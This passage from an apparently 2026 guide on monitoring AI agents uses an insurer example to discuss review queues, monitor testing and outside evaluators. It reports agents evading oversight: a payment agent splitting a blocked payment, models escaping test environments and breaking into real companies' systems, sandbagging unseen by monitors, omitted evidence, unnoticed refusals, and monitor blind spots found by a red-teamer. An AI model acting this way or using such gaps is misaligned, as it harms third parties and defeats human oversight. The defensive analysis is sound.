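| Model judges | Reading every claim for contradictions and missing steps | Minutes | They may accept an analysis that is plausible and wrong |

Outcome checks are the best place to start, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's reasoning. The insurer can compare each payment with the invoice and the policy database, which would have exposed the misread excess on the same day. The check has to take the excess from the policy database, because using the document reader's figure would repeat its mistake.

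The insurer needs people to review questions of judgement, and it should draw their sample from all claims, because a sample of flagged claims would leave out the errors the monitors missed. If adjusters review 400 random claims and find 8 wrong decisions, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The insurer could notice a serious decline in accuracy with a sample this size, but couldn't prove a small improvement.

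Model judges can read all 5,000 claims a day, but a study by Li and colleagues gives a reason for caution about replacing the adjusters with them. The researchers asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws in computer code as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the jury's grades matched the human grades 42% of the time, whereas grading everything "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three models' analyses, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

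In one case, the jury accepted a model's analysis that hidden characters in a piece of text would make a program overflow its memory. Two human reviewers rejected it, though, because the mechanism was impossible. Under stricter instructions that required evidence from the code, the jury graded almost nothing as correct.

The two human reviewers didn't fully agree with each other either. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.56, while the jury's kappa with either of them was about 0.15. The test was small, with at most 59 analyses per model. It was also in a technical field, and model judges might do better on household claims. The insurer can find out by having two adjusters and the judge independently grade the same few hundred claims. If the adjusters agree with each other much more than the judge agrees with them, the dashboard shouldn't present the judge's verdicts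 as an error rate.

On the burst-pipe claim, an outcome check would confirm the amount, and a model judge might well accept the coordinator's reasoning. An adjuster would notice the corroded joint and ask for the old pipe. If the plumber has thrown it away, the adjuster can't establish whether the payment was right, so the review form needs a "cannot determine" box. Without one, the adjuster has to choose between "correct" and "error" without enough evidence, and the dashboard will count the claim accordingly.

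## Can people keep up with what is flagged?

In the earlier worked example, a monitor flagged 1,009 of 1,000,000 sessions, and nine of the flagged sessions were harmful. If the insurer's agents ran a million sessions in a week and a person spent five minutes on each flag, reviewing the flags would take about 84 hours. Someone who also has meetings and paperwork may have 30 hours a week for reviewing, so the insurer would need three people.

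A reviewer can't read a whole session in five minutes, so they work from a summary and a few extracts. The model calls in the burst-pipe claim contain 26,700 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, which take 83 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading 1,009 sessions of that length would take about 1,400 hours, enough work for 47 people.

### How the queue grows

Three reviewers who have 90 hours to do 84 hours of work are busy 93% of the time. They can still fall behind, because flags arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. Reviewers can't save spare time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon.

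For one reviewer, if flags arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *t* is the average review time and *u* is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. With five-minute reviews, the waits are:

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
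| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Three people who share one queue do better, because each flag goes to whoever is free first. The equivalent formula for several reviewers gives an average wait of about 22 minutes for a flag at the insurer during working hours. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute would take 440 more in that time. A fourth reviewer would reduce the average wait to under two minutes.

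The difference is even larger after a surge. Suppose a storm produces 300 extra flags in one morning. Three reviewers can handle 1,080 flags in a week, only 71 more than usually arrive, so they would need more than four weeks to clear the backlog. Four reviewers would need less than four working days.

Nights and weekends add further delay. If the team works from nine to six on weekdays, a flag raised just after six on Friday waits 63 hours. A chart of flags per reviewer would not show this delay, so the dashboard should also show the age of the oldest unreviewed flag.

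### Anthropic's 100,000 flags and 50 reviews

The AI developer Anthropic has published some of the few figures on this problem. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular reporting on how well companies oversee their agents. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.

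A second monitor reads transcripts afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or about one flag in 2,000, go to people. At five minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take 278 reviewers, while reading 50 would take one person about four hours. Anthropic's staff can therefore presumably spend much longer on each case.

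In the Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of all agent activity people review. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so they infer it from Anthropic's statement that the monitor flags one to two in every thousand.

| | If it flags 1 in 1,000 | If it flags 2 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
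| Implied transcripts per week | 100 million | 50 million |
| Human reviews per week | 50 | 50 |
| Share that people review | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |

The arithmetic is right. The report's headline figure of "less than 0.01%" is also true, but 0.01% is at least 100 times higher than this estimate.

The total number of transcripts is less certain. A billion decisions in August is about 226 million a week, which would mean only two to five per transcript. That seems low for agents doing research and engineering, so the two counts may cover different agents, or one task may produce many transcripts. The estimate also covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

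The figure also counts only dedicated safety reviews. Pistillo and colleagues mention "dedicated human safety review" in the body of their report, but their summary refers more broadly to the share of agent activity that people review. Engineers also see agents' work in other ways, such as code review, which The Decoder reports had become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

They estimate that 0.001% to 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding trajectories went to further review. The estimate matches the company's own figures from March. Those figures include alerts from staff tests, so the share for ordinary work was probably lower.

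Pistillo and colleagues also imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, and warn that people who process 50 a week could need years to clear them. At that pace it would take 100 weeks, or just under two years. However, 50 is the number of cases Anthropic's staff review each week, and they may be able to review far more. People usually review one flag in 2,000, so the extra 5,000 would give them only two or three more cases. A serious incident would presumably raise that rate, but according to a note in the report, staff could work faster in an emergency.

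### Triage or delegation?

One reading of these figures is that Anthropic is using its reviewers' limited time sensibly. Most flags for rare events are false, as the base-rate calculation showed, so a person who read all 100,000 would spend nearly all that time on harmless work. Software checks each action before it happens, and people review the cases that look worst.

The other reading is that Anthropic has passed most of its oversight to AI. Other AI systems settle about 99,950 flags a week without dedicated human review. Pistillo and colleagues consider this part of a "handoff", in which companies give agents first the work, then its review, and eventually the decisions. They warn that a monitor may share blind spots with the agents it checks.

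The two readings differ over how many harmful cases the automated review drops. A company could estimate this by having people read a random sample of the dropped flags. Even if they read 300 and found nothing harmful, as many as 1% of all dropped flags could still plausibly be harmful, or about 1,000 cases a week.

Anthropic says in its August risk report, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's own report. The design makes sense as triage, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it works.

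### What reviewing does to the reviewers

People may also make worse decisions when a machine advises them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Anthropic researchers in which an agent was secretly assigned to favour one option. The people working with it chose that option 86% of the time.

The report gives no comparison with people whose agent had no such assignment, so the size of the effect isn't clear. The agent changed about 36 choices in 100 if people would have chosen the option half the time anyway, but only about six in 100 if they would have chosen it 80% of the time.

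Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time. An adjuster who sees "probably harmless" beside a flag is in a similar position, though reading a transcript is a different skill from reading an X-ray.

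Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling many false alarms. A laboratory experiment on a related problem, reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), suggests how much this could matter. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

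About 1% of the insurer's flags are true. If its reviewers missed 30% of the true flags, they would find 6.3 of the nine harmful sessions on average. The better of the two second-stage monitors described earlier would leave 18 flags, 8.1 of them true. If reviewers then missed only 7% of the true flags, they would find 7.5 harmful sessions. Filtering could therefore help people find more harmful sessions even though the filter loses some. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the miss rates for pictures also apply to transcripts.

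Reviewers can also lose skills they stop using. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres began using AI in other examinations and some after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. As a precaution, the insurer could have its adjusters judge some flagged claims from the original file before they see the model's verdict.

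### Putting the riskiest flags first

The cheapest remedy is to reorder the queue. Suppose a tenth of the insurer's flags concern payments or messages to outsiders, and reviewers see these first. With three reviewers, these flags would wait less than two minutes on average, while the others would wait 24 minutes instead of 22.

That works only if the priorities are right. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude models assess each conversation immediately after they respond. The assessment can include the type of harm and a priority. With Claude Fable 5, the system identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

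These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't show how many harmful conversations both systems missed. They also cover conversations in general, and agents' work may be harder to assess.

Jarmak recommends sending each kind of problem to the simplest mechanism that can check it. At the insurer, software can read a payment's size from the ledger and set its priority by a fixed rule, leaving people to judge questions such as whether the policy covers a corroded joint. A wrong priority could leave a harmful case at the back of the queue for weeks, so reviewers should also read a few randomly chosen low-priority flags.

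### Limiting the workload

The insurer could plan for its reviewers to be busy no more than 70% or 80% of the time, and decide in advance what to do when the queue grows too long. It could bring in more reviewers, slow the agents down or raise the monitor's threshold so that it flags less. Raising the threshold is the quickest way to shorten the queue, but it hides the problem, because the number of flags falls while the agents behave as before. If someone changes the threshold, the dashboard should mark the date on the chart.

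These limits are a recommendation based on the arithmetic of queues, and they still need to be tried with people who review agents. Pistillo and colleagues recommend tracking the delays from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. Governments and a company's own managers could treat a sudden increase in these delays as a warning that the company's reviewers are overwhelmed. Anthropic has also proposed that companies report how long reviews take, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

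### Summaries and groups of flags

Having a model search the records first can reduce an impossible backlog to one that people can read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged chats. Anthropic then had a model search every message people had sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. At five minutes each, reading all 133 million chats would take 11 million hours, while reading the 1,197 would take about 100. The count doesn't include any harmful chats the model missed.

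Grouping related flags also saves time. If 40 flags concern payments to the same roofer, one reviewer can examine them as a single case, and will notice a pattern that reviewers might miss if they handled each flag separately. But an unrelated flag may end up in the group and get the same verdict as the rest.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in public beta since 23 November 2026, groups suspicious activity across several requests into a "Safety Case". Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team has to review the flagged transcripts and report back, because Anthropic can't read them. A company that turns on the product therefore needs people to handle these cases.

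A summary can mislead a reviewer even when every word is true. In the earlier example, the payment agent split a blocked £5,400 payment in two. A summary might read: "Payment exceeded the limit. Agent resubmitted within policy." The reviewer would probably close the flag without realising that the agent had got round the limit.

Agents have left things out in real investigations too. METR's analysis agents repeatedly omitted evidence about the Hugging Face attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Agents may also leave work undone without anyone noticing. Webull reports that Claude agents at Anthropic refused parts of a task, and that staff only found out three days later through a manual review. A summary of what the agents had completed could easily have left out the refusals.

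The insurer can reduce the risk by taking amounts, times and blocked attempts directly from its logs and linking each statement in a summary to the original record. It could test the summaries by giving the same 100 flags to two groups of adjusters, one that sees only the summaries and one that reads the full records. If the first group closes ten flags that the second escalates, the summaries are obscuring important information.

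### Authority to stop an agent

A quick review achieves little if the reviewer can't act on what they find. In OpenAI's September incident, a person began reviewing the case within 18 minutes. OpenAI killed the run 2.5 hours later, according to the company's account, which Pistillo and colleagues quote.

The person on duty at the insurer should therefore be able to pause the payment agent without asking anyone. If the insurer's 5,000 daily claims arrive evenly around the clock, a needless half-hour pause delays about 100 of them, which is a small harm compared with a series of wrong payments. The agent's owner should have to approve a restart. The reviewer also needs enough information to recognise a serious case, since OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning on 27 June and still advised that the test could continue.

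Pausing an agent stops it from planning further steps, but a tool or helper that it has already started may keep running. Withdrawing the agent's access to the payment system stops new payments from the agent and anything it started, provided the system rejects the old credentials immediately. It also blocks any other agent that shares the login, and may leave some claims approved but unpaid. The insurer can find these problems in advance by practising both steps on a copy of the system and measuring the time from the flag until the last action stops.

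Some companies let software intervene before a person does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier designed to detect when a model is trying to escape a test environment, block the action, end the task and alert a person. Ending the task matters because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, an agent that is blocked once can keep looking for another way through. The description does not include how often the classifier succeeds.

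Pistillo and colleagues expect long queues to push companies towards letting agents resolve flags as well. They recommend that companies report the flags resolved by agents separately, including their share of the total and how long they took to resolve. If the insurer's dashboard had a single "resolved" column, 1,000 flags closed by another agent would look the same as 1,000 that an adjuster had read.

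## Does a dashboard without warnings mean that nothing is wrong?

Suppose the insurer's dashboard shows no warnings for a month. The agents may have behaved well, or harm may have occurred without appearing on it. For the insurer to notice a harmful action, software has to record it, a monitor has to flag the record, and a person has to review the flag and recognise the harm. If any of these steps fails, the dashboard looks the same as if nothing had happened.

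### Multiplying the chain

Suppose the agents cause 100 harmful cases in a year.

| Step | Success rate | Cases remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Software records the action (coverage) | 80% | 80 |
| A monitor flags the record (sensitivity) | 90% | 72 |
| A person reviews the flag | 100% | 72 |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 50% | 36 |

The insurer detects 36% of the harmful cases (0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.5), even though its monitor has a sensitivity of 90%. A perfect monitor would raise the share only to 40%, while increasing recognition from 50% to 75% would raise it to 54%. If reviewers had time for only half the flags, the share would fall to 18%.

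This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. For example, it assumes that harmful actions are as likely to be recorded as harmless ones, which may be too optimistic. If software records 80% of all actions but only 40% of harmful ones, because unregistered scripts cause much of the harm, the insurer detects 18% of harmful actions. Dependence can also raise the detection rate, since the cases that a monitor flags may be the easiest for people to recognise. The insurer can avoid the assumption by measuring each step's rate only on harmful cases that the previous step caught.

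The example's coverage is realistic even for a leading AI developer. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's own figure of more than 99.9% covered only coding traffic.

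Recognising a problem may be the weakest step. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes a 2025 experiment in which people spent an average of 103 minutes looking for hidden sabotage in each transcript. Given two transcripts, only one of which contained sabotage, they would rate that one as more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87% for the best AI monitor. Newer models may do better, but the insurer's reviewers have only five minutes per flag.

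If the insurer has a 36% chance of detecting each harmful case, it will miss a single case 64% of the time. If there are five unrelated cases, it will miss all of them 11% of the time (0.64⁵). A month without warnings is therefore good evidence that there weren't dozens of unrelated cases, but weak evidence that there weren't one or two. If one unrecorded agent causes all the harm, the insurer will miss every case, however many there are.

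### What zero findings prove

The insurer can also read a random sample of sessions, whether or not a monitor flagged them. Suppose adjusters read 3,000 of a million sessions and find none harmful. If a share *p* of all sessions were harmful, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound on the harmful share is therefore about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 harmful sessions in the million.

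The 95% describes the method: if the true share were above 0.1%, a sample of this size would include a harmful session at least 95% of the time. But the adjusters also have to recognise it. If they recognise only half of harmful sessions, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 2,000 sessions. For *n* sessions and a recognition rate of *r*:

upper bound ≈ 3 / (*n* × *r*)

Ruling out rare harm by reading random sessions takes a lot of time. At five minutes each, 3,000 sessions take 250 hours. In the earlier example, 10 of a million sessions were harmful, so a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including any of them. To bring the upper bound down to 10 in a million, adjusters would have to spend 25,000 hours reading 300,000 sessions, even if they recognised every harmful session they read.

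The bound applies only to the sessions that the insurer sampled from. If a fifth of sessions leave no record, the adjusters learn nothing about that fifth. A sample from March also gives no assurance about a model that the insurer installs in April.

OpenAI's judge found no cases of the highest severity in real conversations with the company's coding agents. It read nearly all of those conversations, so sampling error hardly matters, and the main uncertainty is how many such cases the judge would catch. The table shows how many cases there could be before the judge's chance of missing all of them falls below 5%, assuming that its misses are independent.

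| Judge's sensitivity to the most severe cases | Cases compatible with finding none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The low-severity rows deserve some weight because a model capable of coherent scheming might also be good at hiding it, and the judge could flag such a case but rate its severity too low.

### Anthropic's three breaches

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

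In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

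| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest incidents took place |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations |
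| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |

The earliest incidents went undiscovered for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April they occurred. Once Anthropic searched its records, it found all three incidents in about a day. The tests had run without the monitoring the company normally uses to prevent misuse, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had reviewed the records thoroughly enough. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of publication hadn't noticed anything either.

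Reading runs at random would probably not have found these six. They were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, so a random sample of 3,000 would have missed all six about 88% of the time. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic could search specifically for test runs that had reached the internet. Whenever another company publishes an incident, the insurer can likewise search its own old records for similar events.

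A model judge might have caught some of these runs. In all four attacks on the first company, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real. But Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet and then concluded that it wasn't, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. A judge that accepted this reasoning would have dismissed a real attack, whereas a network log could have shown the outside connection whatever the model believed.

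Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that METR was investigating the incidents.

### How to test the monitoring

An organisation can measure parts of the detection chain before a real incident does.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | How often monitors and reviewers catch known kinds of harm | Kinds that nobody thought to plant; changes in behaviour when a model recognises a test |
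| Replay of a past incident | Whether current monitors would catch it, and how soon | New kinds of incident |
| Random review of unflagged sessions | Harm that monitors missed | Very rare harm; harm that reviewers can't recognise |
| Comparison with staff reports | Whether monitors caught what staff noticed | Harm that nobody noticed |
| Reconstruction exercise | Whether the records can explain a known result | Harm with no visible result; whether a monitor would have flagged it |

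In a planted-case test, METR (2026) gave agents an ordinary software task and a secret side task. The monitor could read the agent's transcript and the ordinary task, but not the instructions for the side task. It gave each transcript a suspicion score, and METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. Fixing that rate makes monitors comparable, because otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every run. But in live use, a 5% rate would produce about 50,000 false flags per million sessions. If the insurer raises the threshold to reduce false flags, its monitor will catch fewer cases than in the test.

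The planted cases also have to be well executed. In the experiment Scale AI describes, agents often ruined their own sabotage, for instance by mentioning the secret goal in a public message, so the researchers left out failed attempts when they compared monitors. A small test also gives only a rough estimate. If a monitor catches 36 of 40 planted cases, its true sensitivity for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

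A model that recognises a test can distort the result. An agent might behave well in a staged test but misbehave when a real opportunity arises, and a model judge might examine an obviously artificial session more carefully than usual. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform in tests without alerting monitors designed to catch this. The insurer can make its tests harder to recognise by copying real claims, changing a few details and mixing the copies into ordinary work.

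Replaying an incident, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face incident, shows whether the company has fixed a known gap. It gives little idea of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar incident, because engineers may have tuned it to the known one. To reduce this problem, the insurer could have one team choose the incidents and another tune the monitor without seeing them.

In a reconstruction exercise, the insurer might choose 20 payments at random from its ledger. Staff would then use only the agents' records to establish who authorised each payment and which documents supported it. If they cannot do this for six of the payments, the insurer has found a problem with its records that a better monitor would not fix.

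A monitor can also fail the day after it passes all these tests, and a broken monitor raises no warnings. Every hour, the insurer could send a harmless test record along the same route as real ones and check that it raises a flag. If the flag doesn't arrive within ten minutes, the dashboard should show "monitoring down" instead of zero warnings. METR and Redwood Research advised OpenAI to check that its monitoring takes place, to run it during tasks as well as at the end, and to retest it periodically.

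### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported on a test of some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to defeat them, with substantial access to internal information and help from Anthropic's staff.

Rein found that some activity never reached the monitors. This included calls to sub-agents, which were missed because of a bug that Anthropic fixed within a day. He also found a reliable way to deceive the monitors, and it still worked when their instructions warned them about it. He suspected that about 5 to 20 basic weaknesses remained that agents could find or exploit.

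The agents were poor attackers. In one test, models had to separate 16 good ideas for getting round Anthropic's controls from 16 bad ones. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human specialist scored about 90%, though on only 12 of the ideas. Agents also usually lacked the inside knowledge that many of the attacks required. These weaknesses offer some reassurance about other companies' reports of no severe cases from the same period, but that reassurance may not last. Rein said much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on agents not knowing how it worked.

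He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), probably within days or weeks, but he thought it was much less likely to catch any particular attack. These views are compatible, because even a 36% chance of catching each attack gives an 89% chance of catching at least one of five unrelated attacks. However, a single missed attack could make later ones easier.

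METR concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. One person tested a subset of systems as they stood in early March. Charnock and colleagues note that, in its published account, METR doesn't mention assessing how Anthropic escalates and reviews flags. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while the public got a summary in March and more detailed findings in May. The findings show that someone with inside knowledge could evade the monitors, but not how often Anthropic's agents did so.

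Apollo Research has also run an external pilot test of an Anthropic monitor that decides whether to allow a coding agent's next action (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026).

### The case for embedded assessors

METR's work at Anthropic was an early example of an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. Charnock and colleagues argue that this lets evaluators examine the monitoring a company actually runs. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a model can't find out whether its sub-agents' calls reach a monitor, but an embedded evaluator can compare the company's documents with its practice and follow up anything odd. If an incident occurs, the contracts and access are already in place.

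Companies worry that evaluators may see or overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work. Company-owned devices, supervised access and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor would reduce this risk. Under US law, certain senior bank examiners must already wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Evaluators may also find something that exposes the company to lawsuits or bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. While assessments remain voluntary, though, a company can avoid the risk by refusing them.

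A harder objection for outsiders is that the assessors may not be independent. The companies choose them, may pay them, and can influence what the public learns. In the test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

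Assessors also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this.

### What has changed since September 2026

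In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic has done more to keep that promise. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these publicly without revealing the redacted information.

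Other evaluators have weaker terms. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers need the company's approval to publish. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against combining such assessments with other significant business.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look for signs that models have worked covertly against their developers, and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from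 employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the promised employee-level access.

The insurer could do something similar on a smaller scale. It could hire an outside tester for two weeks, give them the same access as its own monitoring team, and ask them to try to get harmless test payments past the monitors in a copy of the system. The contract should let the tester list everything they couldn't examine and cover a second visit to check the repairs.

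## What should compliance, risk and executive teams be shown?

An outside tester's list of monitoring gaps goes first to the engineers who can close them. Compliance, risk and executive teams need some of the same information, organised by the decisions they have to make.

### What three products display

Several software companies now offer dashboards for these teams. Microsoft describes an overview page for administrators of Agent 365. GitLab, a software development platform, has an AI Governance Dashboard in beta. Snowflake's *AI Governance* documents a preview page on the company's data platform.

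| | Microsoft Agent 365 overview | GitLab AI Governance Dashboard | Snowflake AI Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Agents in Microsoft's registry | GitLab's own agents and connected coding agents | Cortex Agents, built on Snowflake, and its coding agent, Cortex Code |
| Main figures | Agents, active users and hours of run-time; agents at risk, without owners or with errors | Agents run, sessions and tool calls; activity by project and developer | Users, invocations and billed credits; agents that reach sensitive data or lack governance tags |
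| Time window | Up to 30 days | 7 or 30 days | 7, 30 or 90 days |
| Data delay | No figure given | Cursor and Codex sessions arrive every 30 minutes | Depends on the account's usage and access records |
| Outside agents | Those on platforms that the company connects | Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, after set-up | Not on this page |

The same label can mean different things in different products. Microsoft generally counts an active user when a person sends an agent a prompt and receives a response, while Snowflake counts anyone who invokes an agent. If the insurer had 600 active users in one product and 300 in the other, the total could be anywhere from 600 to 900 people, because some may use both. A payment agent that runs on a schedule would not add to Microsoft's count of active users, however much money it sends. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who warn that the lack of standard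 metrics can produce misleading measures of performance.

Usage figures can appear to grow simply because of when data collection began. Microsoft starts collecting its usage figures when a company activates its Agent 365 licences, so a 30-day total will rise during the first month even if use is steady. In a separate Microsoft usage report, data for SharePoint agents starts on 11 November 2025, almost three months after data for agents that staff configure with written instructions. A chart that spans that date could show an increase only because Microsoft began counting more agents. An organisation needs to save its own monthly figures if it wants to compare this year with last year.

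Usage reports are often days behind. Collab365's *Microsoft adds admin usage report for Copilot agents* says that data for that report becomes available within 72 hours of the end of each day. Microsoft says the Agent Dashboard in Viva Insights, its workplace analytics product, can be up to six days behind. These reports suit a monthly review but are too slow for deciding whether to stop a payment.

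Outside agents are the hardest to identify. Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026) describes a new column that lists the agents behind each data access, from the nearest agent to the top of the chain. For an outside agent, the name and identifier are empty. An investigator could learn that an outside agent had read a customer's medical file, but not which agent it was.

### What the small print changes

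GitLab announced that one audit trail records every agent action, but its *Audit AI events* describes limits. GitLab doesn't store these events until someone switches storage on. A company that runs its own AI gateway also has to configure it to forward them. For some automated processes, GitLab keeps the time, status, model and tool names but no prompts or responses.

Even a complete event log may not record whether an agent had authority to act or whether its result was correct, which is what a compliance officer most needs to know. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists 11 types of event, including the start of a session, a model's response and a failed tool call, but none of them records either fact.

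GitLab normally lists the agent's service account as the author of an event and puts the person who started the session in a separate field. If the session uses that person's own token, the person is listed as the author and the separate field is absent. A compliance officer who searches for a developer only by author will probably miss most of that developer's agent sessions.

Filters need checking too. GitLab limited the first beta of its AI Governance dashboard to its own agents and a seven-day window. Engineers preparing the beta found that two lists ignored the agent filter, according to GitLab's *Scope AI Governance dashboard filters to DAP for the limited beta*. If they hadn't fixed this, the page would have shown activity by all agents beside totals for GitLab's agents alone. A buyer can look for this kind of mistake by comparing the totals with the sum of their parts.

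### Do these dashboards reduce harm?

The vendors' documentation describes what the dashboards display but gives no evidence that they prevent harm. Independent evidence also appears limited. At NIST's 2025 workshops, one participant asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed and whether anyone had assessed them. Rao and colleagues say validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage.

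The insurer could run its own test. If it has 20 claims teams, it could give ten of them, chosen at random, the dashboard for six months. Adjusters who don't know which teams have it would then review a random sample of claims from all 20, and the insurer would compare the rates of wrong payments for teams with and without the dashboard.

Counting reported incidents instead could give the opposite answer. Suppose ten teams without the dashboard cause 50 harmful incidents and report 10, while ten teams with it cause 40 and report 18. The dashboard has reduced harmful incidents by 20%, but reports have gone up by 80%.

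### Records that EU law requires

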